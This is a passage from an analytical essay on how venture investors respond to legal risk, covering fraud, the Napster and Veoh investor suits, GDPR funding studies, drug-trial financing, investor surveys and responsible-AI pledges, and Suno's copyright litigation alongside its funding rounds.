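Fraud is less common where investors have more power, the opposite of what one would expect if they used the board to push companies into misconduct. This suggests that investors with control often use it to prevent fraud, and that part of the recent rise in fraud comes from investors giving up control.

*Due Diligence Dilemma* (Aran and Packin, 2025), written after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, explains why investors skimp on checks even though fraud costs them money. A firm that asks a founder difficult questions may lose the deal to one that does not. All firms might be better off if everyone checked properly, but none wants to be the first to slow down.

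Other findings point to pressure, such as the higher rates of fraud at companies with high valuations or large liquidation preferences. In *Criminal Deception in Silicon Valley*, Weiss and Radoynovska (2026) used court records of founders prosecuted between 2000 and 2023 to trace how the founders built and protected a false picture of their companies. The deception grew as the gap widened between what others expected of the company and how it was doing. Because the study covers only prosecuted founders, it cannot show how many others faced the same gap and told the truth.

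Pressure and poor monitoring can easily occur together. An investor who pays a very high price for shares and gives up a board seat to win the deal raises the founder's target and makes it easier for the founder to lie about reaching it. Broughman and Wansley's theory that investors reward founders for taking risks, rather than ordering them to, also fits a pattern in which misconduct is most common under founder control.

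Evasion of regulators may not follow the same pattern as fraud. When a founder invents customers, investors are usually the victims, so a board they control has good reason to stop it. When a company wins real customers by ignoring a permit rule, its investors may gain as much as the founder, and a stronger board might encourage it. Zenefits' investors, for instance, put in money knowing that some unlicensed selling had probably occurred, and demanded more shares only after learning that the company had misled them about how much had occurred.

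## How venture funding responds when the law changes

Researchers have tested whether changes in the law affect which companies venture investors fund by looking at funding after record companies sued Napster's backers, after an American court ruled in favour of remote video recording, and after the European Union tightened its privacy rules. Drug development offers a different kind of comparison, because venture funds invest heavily in companies that can't sell anything until a regulator approves it.

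### Suing Napster's backers

Hummer Winblad, a San Francisco venture firm, invested $13 million in Napster in 2000, and one of its partners, Hank Barry, ran the company for more than a year. The German media group Bertelsmann lent Napster another $85 million. After the courts shut the service down in 2001, Napster had little money left, so in 2003 the record companies sued its backers. They sought billions of dollars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Defunct Napster's Saga Back in Court*, and venture experts knew of no case in which a court had held investors liable for what their company did.

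Hummer Winblad argued that, at worst, it had helped Napster help its users infringe copyright, and that American law does not punish such indirect help. In July 2004 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel let the case go ahead anyway. According to Ropes & Gray's *Investors Face Potential Liability for Napster's Copyright Infringement* (2004), the record companies had accused the backers of taking control of Napster and directing the infringement, as well as paying for it. Patel did not say how much control would make an investor liable, or discuss whether limited liability protected the backers.

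The record companies settled before any court decided the question. Hummer Winblad settled with Universal and EMI in December 2006. Bertelsmann paid Universal $60 million and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Napster lawsuits near resolution*, paid EMI between $50 million and $150 million. These two settlements therefore cost Bertelsmann more than the original loan.

Ottaviani's *The End is Near* reports that the ruling made investors in similar companies rethink how they controlled those companies, because control had exposed Napster's backers to liability. Liability may therefore not lead investors to restrain founders, since a fund can also reduce its risk by giving up its board seat. Dyck and colleagues found more fraud at founder-controlled companies, so a rule that punishes investors for control could make some misconduct more likely.

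### What happened to digital music

In *Copyright and Innovation*, Carrier (2013) defends the findings of his interviews with 31 executives, founders and investors who had worked in or around digital music. They told him that venture funding for the field dried up after Napster lost in court. One called the suit against Hummer Winblad a "cautionary tale" for investors. Others described a "wasteland" and a lost decade.

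Some of the companies that suffered had tried to obey the law. One said it could block almost all the files the record labels asked it to remove, but the labels wanted all of them removed. Another had set up procedures to comply with copyright law and had attracted interest from leading venture firms. After the labels sued, it offered to pay whatever they asked, but they still wanted it shut down.

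The record labels' approach to licensing also gave start-ups a reason to launch first. An interviewee quoted in TorrentFreak's *How Big Music Threatened Startups and Killed Innovation* said that labels "don't license you if you don't have traffic", so a founder who asked for a license before launching might get no answer. Once a start-up had traffic, the labels charged it for past infringement and might also sue. The bill grew as long as negotiations lasted.

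The potential damages were very large. Viacom's suit over 160,000 works on YouTube exposed Google to as much as $24 billion, according to Jotwell, a site where scholars review legal research. Google could afford to fight, but a start-up usually could not. The labels also threatened to sue some founders personally, which would make cautious founders even more cautious.

Many of these witnesses had lost companies or money to the labels, and Mass Law Blog's *Copyright and Innovation* (2012) warns that some may have held grudges. But Carrier also interviewed former record-company executives, and he sent all 31 interviewees the quotations he planned to use. Twenty-eight confirmed them or suggested small corrections.

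A bigger problem is that Napster lost in court while internet shares were collapsing. Lerner and Rafert (2015), in *Lost in the Clouds*, note that venture investment of all kinds fell by almost 90% between 2000 and 2002. Money for music start-ups would therefore have become scarce even without the lawsuits. The interviews can explain why particular investors stayed away, but not how much of the decline the lawsuits caused.

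Marks, the recording industry's lawyer, disputes that there was a lasting decline. In *Debunking the “Stifling Innovation” Myth*, he says that venture investment in media and entertainment grew by more than half after the Supreme Court ruled against another file-sharing company, Grokster, in 2005. That figure refers to the sector's share of all venture money, which rose from 4.6% to 7.1%. He also says that investors put over $1 billion into music companies in 2011 and 2012. Carrier replies that the sector includes televisions, games and sports facilities, and that an upturn in 2011 does not contradict a bad decade before it. Neither gives a year-by-year count of deals in digital music alone.

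### Veoh

Universal tried the same approach against the backers of Veoh, a video-sharing site that competed with YouTube. Three investors each held one of Veoh's five board seats. A federal judge dismissed the claims against them in 2009, and the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the dismissal in *UMG Recordings v. Shelter Capital Partners*, issuing its final opinion in March 2013.

Universal conceded that funding alone could not make the investors liable, but argued that together they controlled the board and directed the spending. The court replied that Universal had never alleged that the investors agreed to act together. Without that requirement, it said, a plaintiff could sue any group of directors who happened to add up to a majority. The court contrasted the investors with Napster's last backer, which had real power over the company because it was the only available source of money.

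The ruling made it much safer to be one of several investors with one board seat each. It did not protect an investor who controls a company alone, or several who plan its infringement together. Veoh was safe from damages under a law that protects websites from liability for what users upload if they meet certain conditions, including taking down infringing material. The judges worried that if Veoh's investors did not have the same protection, others might hesitate to fund companies like it.

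Veoh's investors won their case, but vLex's *Killing Me Softly With A Song* notes that Veoh went out of business while the litigation continued. An investor deciding whether to back a similar site would have to consider the cost of defending a lawsuit, even successfully, as well as the chance of losing it.

### A ruling in favour of cloud storage

In 2006 the cable company Cablevision announced a video recorder that kept customers' recordings on the company's servers instead of in a box under the television. Broadcasters and film studios sued, and won in March 2007, but an appeals court reversed that decision in August 2008. The case mattered to cloud-computing companies, which store customers' files on remote servers, because some of those files are copyrighted songs and films.

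*The Impact of Copyright Policy Changes on Venture Capital Investment* (Lerner, 2011) was the first study of the effect, and Lerner and Rafert later extended it. They collected data on venture investments in 243 cloud companies and compared the change in the United States after the ruling with the change in the European Union, where it did not apply. The comparison is meant to remove trends that affected both places, such as faster internet connections. They estimated that the ruling, along with unfavourable decisions in France and Germany, led to an extra $728 million to $1.3 billion of investment in American cloud companies over two and a half years.

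The effect appears smaller in the raw figures. Average quarterly investment rose by 41% in the United States, from $131.0 million to $184.7 million, and by 27% in the EU, from $7.0 million to $8.9 million. If American investment had also risen by 27%, its total over those ten quarters would have been only about $180 million lower.

Lerner and Rafert base their $728 million estimate on cloud computing's share of all venture investment in information technology. This implies that, without the ruling, American cloud companies would have received about $112 million a quarter, less than they received before the ruling. A drop is plausible because the period included the financial crisis. But the European comparison group was so small that one large deal could have changed the result.

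Their other tests are more persuasive. Venture investment in internet companies generally did not rise in the same way. Among cloud companies, investment clearly rose for those that store whatever customers upload. The increase was not statistically significant for those that mainly provide ready-made software, which face less risk of copyright claims. Investors were also especially likely to choose cloud companies in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, where the ruling was binding. Aereo, which later lost in the Supreme Court, reportedly set up in New York for that reason.

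The French and German results add little evidence. Lerner and Rafert estimate that a French ruling against an online video recorder reduced investment in French cloud companies by about $16 million over two years, relative to the rest of the EU. But in their data, venture investment in these companies rose from nothing in the three years before the ruling to about $450,000 a quarter afterwards, so the estimate reflects slower growth than in the rest of the EU, not a decline.

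The CCIA, a technology trade association, commissioned the original study. The CCIA's members included Google and Microsoft, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Less Copyright Liability Seen Boosting Cloud Computing Investment* (2011), and both companies had an interest in weaker copyright claims against cloud services. The sponsorship is a reason to give more weight to the tests that could have gone against the sponsor than to the headline estimate, though it does not make that estimate wrong.

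### European start-ups after the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts what companies may do with personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's global revenue. The EU adopted it in April 2016, but companies did not have to comply until May 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compares European technology deals with American ones before and after the law took effect.

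People have quoted very different numbers from this draft. MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding* reports that the number of deals fell by 17.6% and the money raised per deal by 39.6%. Together these imply a fall of about 50%, which is presumably how ITIF, a Washington think tank, arrived at the headline of its *Venture Capital Invested in EU Technology Firms Has Fallen* (2018). But the draft also includes an estimate that total weekly funding in each country and broad technology category fell by $3.38 million from an average of $23.18 million, or only 15%. The results may differ because a few very large deals dominate the total but have little effect on an average percentage change.

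All of these falls are relative to other countries. AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished in the Wake of GDPR* gives the later, published estimate as 36%. But MediaPost's *GDPR Chill* reports that activity was flat in the EU while it grew by 50% in the United States and elsewhere. That would leave Europe a third below where it would have been if it had kept pace, with no decline from the year before.

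The estimate therefore depends on whether Europe would have shared in the boom without the GDPR. The United States cut its corporate tax rate at the end of 2017, which could have widened the gap. But the tax cut cannot be the whole explanation, because Europe also fell behind a group of other countries that included Canada, Israel and India, as the researchers report in a summary for Competition Policy International.

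Two details suggest that the law had some effect. The published version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, found a much smaller change between 2016 and 2018, when companies knew about the rules but did not yet have to follow them. It also found the largest effects among companies that were newer, relied on data or sold to consumers. Such companies tend to handle a lot of personal information, and new ones have little money for lawyers. Research on how an AI statute affects funding likewise needs to examine when its duties begin to apply, because funding may change little when it passes.

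The data end about a year and a half after the GDPR took effect, too soon to tell whether the gap lasted. A follow-up, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), found that American investors became less likely to lead funding rounds for European companies or to fund them alone. Lead investors in completed rounds were also closer to the companies they backed. Perhaps investors found it harder to judge a company's legal risk from another continent.

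These studies count deals, so they don't show whether Europe lost companies that would have misused personal data, which the law was meant to stop, or harmless ones that could not afford to prove their compliance. Wagman received research support from Data Catalyst, a think tank, for both the original study and the follow-up.

### Why drug investors wait for permission

In the United States, a company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to test a new drug on people and again to sell it. Phase 1 trials usually check safety in a few dozen people. Phase 2 trials look for signs that the drug works, often in a few hundred patients, and Phase 3 trials try to confirm the results in a larger group. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval, and the process often takes around ten years. Even so, venture funds invest billions of dollars a year in companies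 that develop drugs.

They can do so partly because each phase gives them a chance to stop. The table shows a hypothetical drug company worth $2 billion if the FDA approves its drug and nothing otherwise. The last column gives the company's value at the start of each stage, minus the remaining costs. These values ignore the cost of waiting, which would lower every figure.

| Stage | Cost ($m) | Chance of success | Value at the start ($m) |
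|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 10 | 60% | 133 |
| Phase 2 | 40 | 30% | 239 |
| Phase 3 | 150 | 60% | 930 |
| FDA review | 0 | 90% | 1,800 |

The drug has a 9.7% chance of approval, so its average payoff is $194 million. If investors spent the full $200 million at the beginning, they would lose $6 million on average. But if they pay for each phase only after the previous one succeeds, they spend an average of $61 million and gain an average of $133 million. Funding rounds in this industry therefore often follow the trial phases, and investors may promise money on condition that a trial succeeds.

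The phases also help the fund meet its deadline. When the hypothetical drug passes Phase 2, the company's value rises from $239 million to $930 million. Early investors can then sell to a large drug company or list the shares, years before any patient buys the drug. Buyers will pay for an unapproved product because the trial results help them estimate its chances of approval.

A patent protects the company while it waits for approval. It normally lasts 20 years from the application, and American law can restore up to five years lost to testing and review. New drugs also get a period in which competitors cannot rely on the original company's trial data to win approval for a copy. In the earlier example of choosing whether to launch or ask first, asking gave competitors time to catch up, so success was worth only $200 million. If a patent kept them out and raised the value of success above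 $750 million, the fund would prefer that the company ask first.

A drug company would gain very little by launching before approval. The FDA can have unapproved drugs seized, prosecutors can bring criminal charges, and doctors and insurers would mostly refuse to use or pay for the drugs. A ride-hailing company could attract passengers before the city acted, but a drug company needs trial results to persuade doctors.

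Having to wait before selling a product still keeps some useful, lawful projects from finding a backer. The economists Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams found in 2015 that companies neglect cancer treatments that need long trials, such as those for early-stage disease, because more of the patent term passes before the drug can be sold.

### Which rules investors heed

Investors appear to respond to the rules they expect someone to enforce. Record companies could sue immediately for more money than any start-up had, and by Carrier's account investors left digital music. Cities were slow to enforce their taxi rules, and investors gave Uber billions. This complicates the idea that venture funds select for rule-breakers. A fund with no fixed preference for them may back a founder who ignores permits in one market and a founder who spends ten years satisfying the FDA in another, based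 on how much it expects each rule to cost.

Changes in funding are weaker evidence of how companies behave. None of these studies checked whether companies that still raised money under a stricter rule obeyed it. Some of those companies may have become better at hiding violations, or may already have had investors who cared less about the law.

A strict rule is also more likely to scare investors away from lawful companies if they can't find out beforehand which companies are lawful. The FDA tells a drug company whether its product is acceptable before the first sale, and one attraction of proposals to license AI models is that they would give AI companies a similar early answer. Veoh could find out whether it was lawful only by defending itself in court, and it had gone out of business by the time the appeals court confirmed that the law protected it.

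## What investors say they look for

Funding figures suggest that venture investors take legal risk into account, but they don't show how investors think about it. Surveys and investors' own statements offer some evidence, although people who explain their motives in public may leave things out or boast.

### What 885 investors ranked first

Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2019), in *How do venture capitalists make decisions?*, report answers from 885 venture investors at 681 firms. They emailed investors between November 2015 and March 2016, using lists from three business schools, a fellowship programme, the industry's trade association and a commercial database. Response rates ranged from 19% to 37% on the business-school and fellowship lists, and were 7% or lower on the other two. The firms that took part managed 63% of American venture money.

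The researchers promised to keep individual answers confidential, which gave investors less reason to try to look good. Even so, the median respondent placed their previous fund in the top quarter of the industry. Either unusually successful investors replied or some respondents overrated their funds.

The table shows what percentage of firms named each factor as important when deciding whether to invest, and what percentage ranked it first. The last two columns cover firms that invest only in information technology (IT) or only in healthcare.

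| Factor | Important (%) | Ranked first (%) | First, IT only (%) | First, healthcare only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management team | 95 | 47 | 50 | 32 |
| Business model | 83 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Product or technology | 74 | 13 | 12 | 34 |
| Size of market | 68 | 8 | 13 | 6 |
| Valuation | 56 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Fit with the fund | 50 | 14 | 9 | 9 |
| Investor's ability to add value | 46 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
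| Industry | 31 | 6 | 3 | 9 |

The table doesn't include legal or safety risks because the survey by Gompers and colleagues offered only these eight factors and "Other". An investor who worried about a lawsuit would have had to choose "Other" or treat the lawsuit as part of the business model. The question about why investments failed also left out these risks, so one of Aereo's backers would have had to classify the Supreme Court's decision as something like "industry conditions" or "bad luck".

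The healthcare column suggests that some investors did have regulation in mind. An investor who ranks a drug company's product first may be thinking largely about FDA approval. Gompers and colleagues offer a different explanation, that patents and other assets matter more in healthcare than the people running the company.

The survey also can't show whether investors prefer founders who are willing to break rules. When asked which qualities matter most in a management team, investors could choose from ability, industry experience, entrepreneurial experience, teamwork and passion, but not honesty.

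Investors at 49% of firms said that choosing the right companies contributed most to the value of their investments, while those at 27% said that helping companies afterwards did. These answers concern profit rather than conduct, but they fit a selection effect slightly better than a treatment effect. But investors also spent an average of 18 hours a week working with companies they had already funded, which gave them plenty of time to influence those companies.

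Investors also said they were fairly inflexible about board control in negotiations. Yet Ewens and Malenko found that investor control of boards had become much less common by then. Both could be true if investors insist on a seat or a veto rather than a majority, but what investors say they demand is a poor guide to who ends up in control.

The memos that venture firms write when they decide to invest would be better evidence, because firms don't write them for the public. Kaplan and Strömberg read such memos for a 2004 study that Gompers and colleagues summarise. The memos mostly covered the team, the market, competition, the product and the business model, much as the survey answers do.

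The AI boom does not seem to have changed these priorities much. In a survey that PitchBook (2025) ran with the technology conference Web Summit, 30% of investors put the executive team's experience first and 25% the business model. The warning signs they cited most often were an inexperienced or unbalanced founding team and an unclear business model.

### Amnesty's letters

Amnesty International's *Risky Business* (2021) covers 50 of the largest venture firms and three accelerators, which give very young companies training and some money. Amnesty searched their websites and wrote to all 53 to find out whether they checked that a company's product would not violate human rights, for instance by helping a government persecute a minority.

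Only six of the 53 investors replied to Amnesty, which found no evidence of human-rights checks at 44 of them. Another eight said they carried out human-rights checks or broader social and environmental ones, but gave too little detail to judge. Only the European firm Atomico seemed like it might meet the standard in the United Nations' guidelines for businesses.

Amnesty counts a firm that provides no evidence as failing in its responsibilities. Under the guidelines, companies should account for their checks, so this is a fair criticism of the firms' openness. Their failure to provide evidence is a weaker sign of what they do in private, and Amnesty acknowledges that some may have unpublished policies. Four more firms responded when the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, a campaign group, later invited them to answer the report.

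The two organisations repeated the exercise for generative AI. Amnesty International's *Silicon Shadows* (2023) examines the ten largest venture firms that had invested in it, along with two accelerators, Y Combinator and Techstars. None of the 12 replied to either of two letters. Nine scored zero out of 16, including Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital and Y Combinator, which had backed 37 generative-AI companies. Techstars scored 12, Insight Partners eight and General Catalyst six.

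Techstars and Insight answered Amnesty in 2021 but not in 2023, even though they had the best scores. A firm's failure to answer is therefore weak evidence about its practices.

The scores are also based on human-rights standards, which go beyond what national laws require, so a firm could insist that every company it funds obey the law and still score badly. Insight, for example, said it looked at whether companies complied with privacy laws such as the GDPR, but did not mention human rights in describing how it vets them.

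### Letting fires burn

Some investors have openly advised founders to put growth ahead of order. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a partner at the venture firm Greylock, calls his version "blitzscaling", which means growing as fast as possible, even wastefully, to reach a huge size before competitors do. In *Building Ecosystems of Adaptability*, he and Chris Yeh write that founders may have to give up careful planning, cautious investment and courteous service.

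Hoffman compares a fast-growing company's problems to fires, some of which it should leave burning while it fights deadlier ones. In an interview with Fortune (2018), he gives the example of PayPal, where he was an early executive. Emailed complaints were growing exponentially, but the company judged that it could survive poor ratings for a while. According to the Computer History Museum's *Blitzscaling*, the aim was to free up resources to serve millions more customers later. Hoffman told Fortune that founders should ask what they must do and what they can ignore in order to grow, though he did not mean that a company should always ignore its customers.

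Hoffman's example involves unanswered emails, which are not a crime, so it does not recommend breaking the law. Whether a founder could apply his advice to a legal violation depends on what counts as a deadly fire. Operating without a licence in PayPal's industry can be a felony, which would surely count, but a small fine for ignoring a taxi rule might not. PayPal's test was whether the company could survive the problem, and that test is of little use when most of the damage falls on other people.

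Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, came much closer to recommending that founders break the law first and deal with the consequences later. Fortune (2024) reported on a talk at Stanford University in which he suggested that students ask an AI model to copy the video app TikTok and "steal all the music". He said he was not arguing that anyone should steal music illegally. But he also said that if the product took off, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur would "hire a whole bunch of lawyers to go clean the mess up", and that if nobody used it, the theft would not matter.

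Schmidt retracted a different part of the talk, in which he had blamed Google's remote-work policy for its problems in AI. Royle (2024) reports that he told the Wall Street Journal he had misspoken about the company's working hours. The newsletter The Deep View pointed out that he did not officially retract his other comments, and his spokesperson declined to discuss them with Fortune.

His reasoning matches the earlier example, in which a fund prefers to launch first because a fine costs nothing if the product fails. It is less convincing if the product succeeds, since Napster became popular and had lawyers but still went bankrupt.

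Schmidt knows Silicon Valley well, so his description of what its entrepreneurs do deserves some weight. But he was trying to provoke a room of students, and Hoffman was promoting a book. Neither was explaining why he had invested in a particular company.

### Investment that depended on free training data

Andreessen Horowitz gave a more formal account of how its investments depended on the law in *Comments of a16z* (2023), its reply to the US Copyright Office, which had asked for views on AI that August. Developers had trained many of their models on copyrighted text, pictures and music without paying for them. The firm argued that this was fair use, an exception in American law that allows some copying without permission. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Andreessen Horowitz’s thoughts on AI*, the firm also said that models are not stores of copyrighted works and that their output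 is rarely similar enough to a particular work to infringe its copyright.

In passages quoted by The Lever, a16z wrote that investors had put billions of dollars into AI on the understanding that "any copying necessary to extract statistical facts is permitted", and that changing the rule would disrupt "settled expectations". The Deep Dive's *A16z Wants to Ignore AI Copyright Issues* quotes the firm's warning that making developers bear the cost of copyright liability would "either kill or significantly hamper" their work.

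This argument depends on whether the law was settled. American courts had allowed some large-scale copying, notably for Google's searchable collection of books. But when Andreessen Horowitz wrote, no court had decided whether training a generative model was fair use. The Association of American Publishers (2023) replied that copyright owners vigorously disputed that they should stop objecting because developers had already invested so much.

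If the law was unsettled, investors had put in money expecting it to be settled in their favour, and were now citing the amount they had invested as a reason to settle it that way. A company that has become too big to ban relies on similar pressure, except that enforcement would hurt its users rather than its investors.

Andreessen Horowitz wrote its submission to influence officials, so it had good reason to exaggerate how much investment depended on free copying. It also had reason to call the law settled, because admitting the legal risk would have weakened its case. The firm later helped pay for political campaigns over AI law. An investor in the music generator Suno was franker, and said he had knowingly accepted the risk of a lawsuit from record labels. The submission still shows that Andreessen Horowitz had thought about copyright and understood how much an unfavourable rule could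 cost.

### The responsible-AI pledge

Two weeks after that submission, 35 investors, including General Catalyst, Lux Capital and Mayfield, publicly promised to encourage more caution. Axios (2023) reported that Responsible Innovation Labs, a non-profit, launched voluntary commitments alongside the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo.

A start-up that signs the commitments agrees to get its leaders' support for responsible AI, be open about its systems, forecast their risks and benefits, test them for safety and keep improving them. The investors made a looser promise, quoted by Amnesty International, to "make reasonable efforts" to encourage companies they fund to sign, consult the commitments when vetting AI start-ups, and foster responsible practices.

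Hemant Taneja, General Catalyst's managing partner and a co-founder of the non-profit, gave his reasons in Axios' *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing* (2023). He expected every company to eventually depend on AI models that are "effectively black boxes", and he wanted to work out how to use them responsibly in areas such as education. A Commerce Department official called such commitments a possible "bridge to regulation".

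Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, refused, answering "Absolutely not", according to Axios' *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future* (2023). His reasons were probably those in an essay he had published a few weeks earlier, in which he denounced ideas such as "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management" as parts of a long campaign against technology. Other critics also wanted faster development. Ben's Bites' newsletter item *Responsible Innovation Lab* describes people on X mocking the signatories as a list of investors that founders should avoid.

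That mockery makes the pledge somewhat more credible, because a firm that signed could lose deals with founders who disliked it. Andreessen's refusal may have helped his firm attract those founders, as well as reflecting what he believed. Many other venture firms neither signed nor refused.

It is much harder to tell what the signatories have done since. Amnesty reported in late 2023 that General Catalyst and Insight, both signatories, were introducing checks for problems such as bias and discrimination. But outsiders cannot easily judge whether a firm has made "reasonable efforts", and public examples of a signatory rejecting a company because of the pledge are hard to find.

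A more recent survey covers venture investors in general and does not separate those who signed. In *Pioneering VC Survey*, Fehlinger (2026) reports that 73% of 56 investors thought companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially. But according to ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*, only 14% rated their own firm's ability to assess AI risks as good, and 27% thought they had enough expertise. UK Private Capital (2026), a trade body, adds that fewer than half included responsible AI in their checks before investing.

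The organisers promote responsible investing, and one of them, Reframe Venture, invited readers of its newsletter to take part. Those who responded probably care more about the subject than most investors do, so the 73% figure is likely too high for the industry as a whole. The low figures are more informative, since firms with less interest in the subject are unlikely to be better prepared. However, the organisers also offer training and a tool for assessing AI risks, which gives them a reason to emphasise the gap.

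Venture funds may respond more to their own investors, known as limited partners, than to a voluntary pledge. *Investors Backing Venture Capital Are Concerned by the Social Impact of AI* (Fehlinger, 2025) reports that 75% of limited partners in another survey considered the harmful side effects of data and AI a significant long-term investment risk. About half of the 56 venture investors expected questions about responsible AI when they next raised a fund. They could ignore Amnesty's letters with little consequence, but a pension fund can decline to invest if its questions go unanswered.

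## AI companies that were funded while being sued

In June 2024, three major record companies sued Suno, a start-up whose software generates songs from written descriptions. Over the next two years, investors put more than $650 million into Suno, and its valuation rose from $500 million to $5.4 billion. One of its early investors had explained before the lawsuit why he accepted the legal risk, so the case offers unusually direct evidence of an investor's reasoning.

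### An investor who did not want licences

Antonio Rodriguez of the venture firm Matrix Partners, an investor in Suno, told Rolling Stone in March 2024 that possible lawsuits were "the risk we had to underwrite". He said he probably would not have invested if Suno had started out with record label deals, because it "needed to make this product without the constraints". Music Business Worldwide reprinted his remarks in *Suno could get sued by the record business*.

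Rodriguez's remark comes close to describing a selection effect. He said he would probably have turned down a more cautious version of Suno, but he did not say that he told the company to copy anything. Still, founders who learn that licences put investors off have a reason not to seek them, so investors' choices can also change how companies behave.

Rodriguez may have objected to the labels' delays and conditions more than to paying them. Carrier's interviewees had described labels that refused to license a music service until it had traffic. Rodriguez probably knew about such problems because he had worked with the Echo Nest, a music-data company that Spotify bought in 2014.

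Universal and Sony now quote his remark against Suno in UMG Recordings' *First Amended Complaint* (2026). They have not named any investor as a defendant, but they have included ten unidentified defendants, who could be anyone who supervised the copying and profited from it. After the Veoh ruling, an investor with only one of several board seats would be hard to hold liable on that basis.

The table sets Suno's legal troubles beside its funding rounds.

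| Date | Legal event | Funding round |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | – | $125 million at a $500 million valuation |
| June 2024 | Universal, Sony and Warner sue over 560 recordings | – |
| January 2025 | GEMA, a German royalty-collecting society, sues in Munich | – |
| November 2025 | Warner settles and becomes a partner | $250 million at $2.45 billion |
| May 2026 | Universal and Sony ask to add 61,026 recordings | – |
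| June 2026 | – | Over $400 million at $5.4 billion |
| July 2026 | Munich court rules for GEMA | – |
| August 2026 | US judge allows a claim about downloading from YouTube but refuses to add the recordings | – |
| September 2026 | Suno releases licensed models; Universal and Sony sue again over 60,202 recordings | – |
| October 2026 | Suno asks the court to pause the second suit | – |
| November 2026 | Owners of rights to Elvis Presley and Eminem songs sue | – |

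### Why the price kept rising

The original lawsuit over 560 recordings could have cost Suno about $84 million at the legal maximum of $150,000 per work. The labels then used audio-fingerprinting software to search Suno's training data for their music. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future*, the labels asked on 21 May 2026 to add songs that would have raised the maximum above $9 billion, and they called those songs "only a small fraction" of the matches.

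Less than two weeks later, Suno's chief executive announced the round at a $5.4 billion valuation (Shulman, 2026, *The Next Chapter for Suno*). Investors had probably agreed on the price before the labels filed their request, but the scale of the copying should not have surprised them, because Suno had already admitted in court that it trained on tens of millions of recordings, which "presumably included" some that the labels owned.

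A company can still be valuable to investors even if a lawsuit could bankrupt it. If investors thought Suno had a one-in-five chance of losing everything in court and would otherwise be worth $6.75 billion, they could still value it at $5.4 billion, a fifth less. They wouldn't have to contribute to a $9 billion judgment themselves. The damages could also be far lower, since the usual legal minimum is $750 per work, or about $45 million for the 60,202 recordings in the second suit. Suno would owe nothing for infringement if its copying was fair use.

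Meanwhile, the business was growing quickly. *The VC betting $5.4 billion that Suno is the future of music* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that Suno had 2 million paying subscribers and $300 million in annual recurring revenue. Amy Wu Martin of Menlo Ventures, who led the firm's investment in November 2025 and invested again in June, told Lazarus that people enjoy making songs for themselves even if nobody else listens. Wu Martin declined to discuss what would happen if Suno lost in court and had to pay the labels a share of its income. Investors have good reason to avoid that question during a lawsuit, particularly after the labels put Rodriguez's answer in their complaint.

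Raising money may also attract more plaintiffs. In *Poseidon v Suno* (2026), another rights owner cites the $250 million round as evidence that Suno profits from infringement. Investors' money makes a company more worth suing, even though it is not profit. A music publisher and a group of musicians including Jason Isbell filed further suits in the summer of 2026. Groups that own rights to songs by Elvis Presley and Eminem also sued in November (Chen, 2026, *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement*).

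### Licences after 100 million users

Warner settled with Suno in November 2025, the same month Suno raised $250 million. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes 'landmark' deal with Suno*, Suno would retire its existing models once it had licensed replacements, stop free users from downloading songs and limit paying users' monthly downloads. Suno also bought Songkick, a concert-listing service, from Warner.

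Viacom's lawsuit against YouTube lasted seven years before the two companies settled. Oreskovic (2025), in *What Warner Music's settlement with Suno says about the AI bubble*, takes Warner's much faster settlement as a sign that the record labels expect the AI boom to last. Suno's new funding may also have mattered, because the company could now afford a long case or a large payment. Warner and Suno did not publish the price, so it is hard to tell how much Warner gave up.

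Suno released its licensed models, called v6, in September 2026. An executive told Axios that Suno had trained them on Warner's music and on data from its own users (*Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*). The music companies BMG and Believe were adding their catalogues. Five months earlier, Believe had blocked distribution of music made with Suno.

Suno kept some of what it gained from copying first, even after replacing its models. It drew on technical lessons and information about users' preferences from the earlier models, which had also attracted many of the users whose data it now trained on. Universal and Sony argue that this was a roundabout way to train on their unlicensed music, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*. Suno also had more than 100 million past users when it approached its licensing partners,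 which it would not have had if it had asked for licences before launching.

American courts have not yet decided whether Suno's training was fair use. In August 2026, Judge F. Dennis Saylor allowed Universal and Sony to add a separate claim about how Suno obtained the recordings. Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube* explains that Suno used free software to download audio from YouTube. The labels say this bypassed a "rolling cipher", which encrypts the address of each media file.

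American law forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Suno argues that YouTube's cipher controls copying rather than access, because anyone can already watch the videos. Saylor said he would need evidence about how the software works. Suno could conceivably win on the training claim and still lose on this one, for which the labels are asking up to $2,500 per act of circumvention.

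Saylor refused to add the 61,026 recordings because that would delay a decision on fair use, but he suggested that the labels could sue separately, which they did a month later. According to *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026), a page on PayAuthors, a website that tracks copyright claims against AI companies, the main motions in the first case are now due in June 2027. By then, Suno will have had almost four years to grow since releasing its first test version.

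The law firm CMS reports that a court in Munich, Germany, ruled on 31 July 2026 that Suno infringed copyright by storing protected songs in its model and supplying them to users. The court ordered Suno to stop using the songs without permission and to pay damages, though it has not yet set the amount and Suno can appeal. The ruling does not bind American courts.

### Udio settled from a weaker position

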